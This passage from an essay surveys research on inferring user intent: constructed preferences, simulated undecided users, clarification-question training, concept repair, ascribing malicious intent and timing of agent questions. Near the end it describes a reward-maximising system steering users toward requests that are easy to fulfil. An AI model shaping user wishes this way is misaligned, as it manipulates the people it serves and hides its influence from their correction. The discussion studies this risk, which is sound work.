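Psychologists found similar problems with simple bets. In experiments that began around 1970, Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic showed that many people choose a likely small prize over an unlikely large one, yet put a higher price on the unlikely one. For example, someone might choose a 90 percent chance of $10 over a 10 percent chance of $90, but want $8 to sell the first bet and $12 to sell the second. A system would rank the first bet higher if it inferred this person's preferences from the choice,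 and the second if it used the prices. Lichtenstein and Slovic came to think that people often construct a preference while answering.

One could reply that she has a single stable preference and that one of the two methods measures it badly. Critics made the same reply to Saperstein and Penner about changes in recorded race. But to find out which method is wrong, we would need another way to learn what she prefers, usually by asking her another question.

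Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite this research in arguing that preferences are not basic. They think people construct preferences from reasons and values, such as honesty or beauty, and they raise several objections to making preferences the target of alignment:

- Behaviour doesn't reveal preferences on its own. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that the same actions fit both a person who pursues her goals and a person who systematically works against them.
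- People can't always rank their options. Someone may have to choose between staying in a democracy at severe risk of poverty and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. If she were merely indifferent, an extra $100 on one side would settle the matter, and it probably wouldn't. A utility function has no way to represent this.
- Preferences change. A system could try to satisfy the preferences a user would have if she were better informed, which works if she changed her mind because she learned something. It doesn't work if her tastes simply drifted, since neither her old nor her new preferences are better informed.

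One proposal is that AI systems should follow standards suited to their roles, and that everyone affected should negotiate those standards. A good assistant, for instance, would admit uncertainty, help with a hard choice without pretending to know which option is best, and let the user's values change without manipulating them.

The first two objections are less serious for everyday tasks. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that people are usually willing to trade off their values when they buy groceries or plan a trip, so a single score can work there. They also accept that an assistant with the right standards still has to learn each user's preferences. It would still have to work out which files are the old ones, but it would not be allowed to make its task easier by changing what the user wants. The proposal departs substantially from common practice. Of the 281 papers that Dönmez and Falenska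 reviewed, 75 treated alignment as combining and optimising preferences.

### Modelling the undecided user

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tried to represent indecision formally in *DiscoverLLM*. Their simulated user has a tree of wishes that run from vague to specific, such as "an animal", then "a pet", then "a cat". At first she knows only the vague ones, and she can't mention a wish until she has discovered it. She discovers a more specific wish when the assistant shows her something that satisfies it or asks about it directly, and near misses can also bring her closer. If she knows only that she wants a pet, the question "what type of pet?" doesn't help her, but a draft about a cat may make her realise she wants a cat. The assistant earns a point for each wish she discovers and loses points for long messages.

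In simulated conversations about creative writing, a small model trained this way uncovered 45 percent of the wishes that counted towards the score. The original model, instructed to help users explore, uncovered 39 percent. Kim and colleagues also had 75 people each write a story, poem or essay with one of three models. Of those who used the trained model, 84 percent rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80 percent for the original model and 72 percent for the original with instructions. Each group had about 25 people, so the difference between 84 and 80 percent is one person.

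The simulation also nearly returns to treating the user's goal as fixed. Kim and colleagues build each tree from a finished text or drawing, so every wish exists before the conversation starts and only the user's awareness of it changes. They acknowledge that they model how users discover intentions, not how they construct them, and that their simulated user never abandons a wish. They found a real change of mind in only 4 of the 75 human conversations, so the simplification may be good enough for a short writing task. But the assistant in the simulation can't lead users to want something that isn't already in the tree, so training there can't teach it to avoid doing this to real people.

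### When models ask

Language models have often guessed what a user meant when they should have asked. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten now-outdated models, such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 questions, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked to judge whether a question was ambiguous, most models recognised 60 to 80 percent of the ambiguous ones. When given only the question, even the models most inclined to ask for clarification did so only about 5 percent of the time. Su and Cardie suspect this was because training had rewarded direct answers.

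Training can also teach a model to ask better questions. Pranav M R and colleagues took detailed descriptions of photographs, removed up to 15 details from each, and rewarded a small model for recovering them by questioning a simulated user. With one question per missing detail, the trained model recovered 78 percent of the details, compared with 28 percent for the original model. Without questions, the trained model recovered 14 percent and the original 15 percent, so training had improved the model's questions rather than its guesses.

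They then ran a preregistered study in which 76 people made 456 attempts to get a model to reproduce a photograph. Participants wrote a description and answered the model's questions for as long as they liked. With the trained model, they answered 2.81 questions on average instead of 4.90 and finished in 440 seconds instead of 534, though they and the model exchanged more words. The trained model's questions also improved the final image's similarity to the photograph about twice as much as the original model's questions did, by the researchers' measure.

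The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so they always had a definite goal, but they still left out enough details for the questions to help. This is good evidence that models can learn to find out what users have failed to say. Pranav M R and colleagues accept that they would need further experiments to test whether the method also helps users whose preferences are uncertain or changing.

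### Repairing a concept

Even a user who knows what she wants may use a word differently from the system. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) imagine a user asking an AI system to redesign a poster so that a five-year-old would like it more. She is thinking of bold shapes and less text, but the system produces bright colours and cartoons. If she replies that the result is "too childish", her reply still doesn't specify whether the problem is the colours, the lettering or the pictures.

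One proposal is for the system to display its working interpretation of the request, including the features it considers relevant, their values and their order of priority. The requester can then repair the interpretation by adding information about the situation ("people will see this from across a school hallway"), suggesting another way of thinking about it ("more like a children's museum than a birthday party"), or editing the interpretation directly ("readability matters more than novelty"). The exchange can stop when the remaining differences no longer matter for the task. The two sides may settle on an interpretation that neither had at the start.

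In the earlier example, the system could reply that it takes "old" to mean "not opened for a year" and list the files. The user might then notice her tax records on the list and realise that age was never what mattered to her. Critics of the race column similarly ask researchers to publish their categories and the reasons for them, but here the person affected can change the definition before anyone uses it.

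Subramonyam and colleagues have not tested the method with users. They apply it to problems people had reported with three earlier systems and suggest how an exchange might have solved them. They also warn that the displayed interpretation need not match what goes on inside the model, so a user could approve a sensible definition of "old" and still have the wrong files deleted.

### Intent that users state and intent that systems ascribe

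A user who says "I meant the drafts" is in a similar position to someone who states their own gender or race. She can be wrong about the details, for instance if she has forgotten that one draft is the only signed copy, but nobody else is better placed to say what she meant. The constructionist criticism applies to stated intent in a limited form. A system would be wrong to treat an intention she formed during the conversation as a lasting trait, but it can largely avoid this by recording when she stated it and letting her revise it.

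Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to changing a person's race in a causal model is also weaker when applied to user intent. We can easily imagine the same user wanting to delete different files, because what she wants done with her files is not part of her social position.

A system that decides whether a request is malicious is ascribing intent. It classifies the user from the outside, as a police officer does when he records a suspect's race. Suppose 100,000 people use a chatbot and 100 of them have stolen a phone. Half of the thieves send a particular request about unlocking a phone, and so do 1 percent of the other users. The chatbot receives this request from 50 thieves and 999 other people, so the probability that a given sender is a thief is under 5 percent.

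User correction barely helps in this case. If every honest user says the phone is theirs and 90 percent of thieves say so too, that reply only lowers the probability that the user is a thief from 4.8 to 4.3 percent. A user has authority over her own intentions, so her explanation settles which files she meant, but it is weak evidence when she might be lying.

An observer can also misclassify people from some groups more often than others. If honest users from one community phrase the request this way 2 percent of the time, and other honest users do so 1 percent of the time, the first group will be falsely suspected twice as often. ProPublica found this kind of gap in COMPAS scores. It can happen even if the chatbot doesn't know anyone's race, but an auditor would need race labels to detect it.

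The category "malicious" also depends partly on social facts. A security tester and a burglar may both want to get into the same company's network and may type the same request, but the company has given only the tester permission. But whether someone plans to rob the company does not depend on how the chatbot classifies them, so the chatbot can be wrong about it.

A developer can avoid some judgments about user intent by assessing the request instead of the person. If an answer would be very dangerous in the hands of even 5 percent of the people who ask for it, the system can refuse everyone without accusing anyone. But the developer still has to label which answers are harmful, and honest users don't get an answer.

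Vague requests are harder to assess. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a model trained to explore unclear intentions might help someone develop a harmful one. They found no significant decline on established safety benchmarks, but describe this check as small and limited.

### When correction fails

The best reason to think that the lesson of race and gender does not carry over to stated intent is that a user can correct the system herself. A defendant may never learn that a clerk recorded his race wrongly, and he can't change the county's categories by himself. A user who sees the wrong files on a list can say so in seconds, and the system can change its estimate of her intent without affecting anyone else. But this depends on her noticing the mistake in time, on nobody else having a say, and on her knowing what she wants independently of the system.

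On a long task without supervision, she may notice too late. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, gave AI agents tasks with one piece of information missing and supplied it at different points. Across 84 versions of tasks, they ran more than 6,000 trials. On one benchmark, these were the average chances that at least one of three attempts would succeed:

| When the agent got the information | Missing goal | Missing input, such as a data source |
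|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 10% of the way through | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| 30% | 0.50 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 70% | 0.39 | 0.32 |
| 90% | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Never | 0.40 | 0.33 |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying the goal loses nearly all its value after the first 10 percent of the task. This slightly overstates the result, since about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30 percent. The tasks took only 6 to 20 actions, so "10 percent" means the first or second action, and some of the averages come from few tasks. But the pattern is plausible, because an agent that has spent half its time on the wrong goal has to start again.

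The agents rarely asked early enough. In 300 further sessions where they could ask questions, GPT-5.2 did so in 52 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did ask, their first question came on average 43 and 50 percent of the way through, respectively. Newer models have replaced all three, but any agent that deletes files before asking will have the same problem.

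Correction also fails when several users disagree. Suppose Ana and Ben share a folder. Deleting the drafts is worth 1 to Ana, who wants the space, and −2 to Ben, who wants a record of the changes. According to a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi, the system must maximise a weighted sum of the users' utilities if it and the users satisfy certain conditions of rationality and it respects any preference the users all share. With equal weights, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, so the system keeps the drafts. If Ana's weight is three times Ben's, the total is 3 − 2 = 1, so the system deletes them. Even if both users tell the system exactly what they want, this doesn't determine the weights. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would rather have people agree on norms. Here, the norm might be that nobody deletes a colleague's work without asking.

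Finally, the system may have shaped the wish it satisfies. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a system maximising its reward across many requests has an incentive to steer users towards requests that are easy to fulfil. If it receives a reward of 0.9 for sorting files by date and 0.5 for judging which drafts still matter, it gains by persuading the user that date is what counts. She would then be satisfied with the result and have no reason to correct it. This is a small-scale version of Großmann's worry that AI systems can change the intentions they are supposed to match.

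A record of where an intention came from would make such influence easier to detect. Benthall and Haynes recommended similar records for racial labels. Ram and colleagues found that AI systems rarely record whether the user or the system contributed an intention, and almost never distinguish tentative wishes from firm decisions. With such a record, an auditor could see that the user chose "not opened for a year" from a list where the system had put it first. The auditor could then reverse the list for other users and see whether they also chose it.
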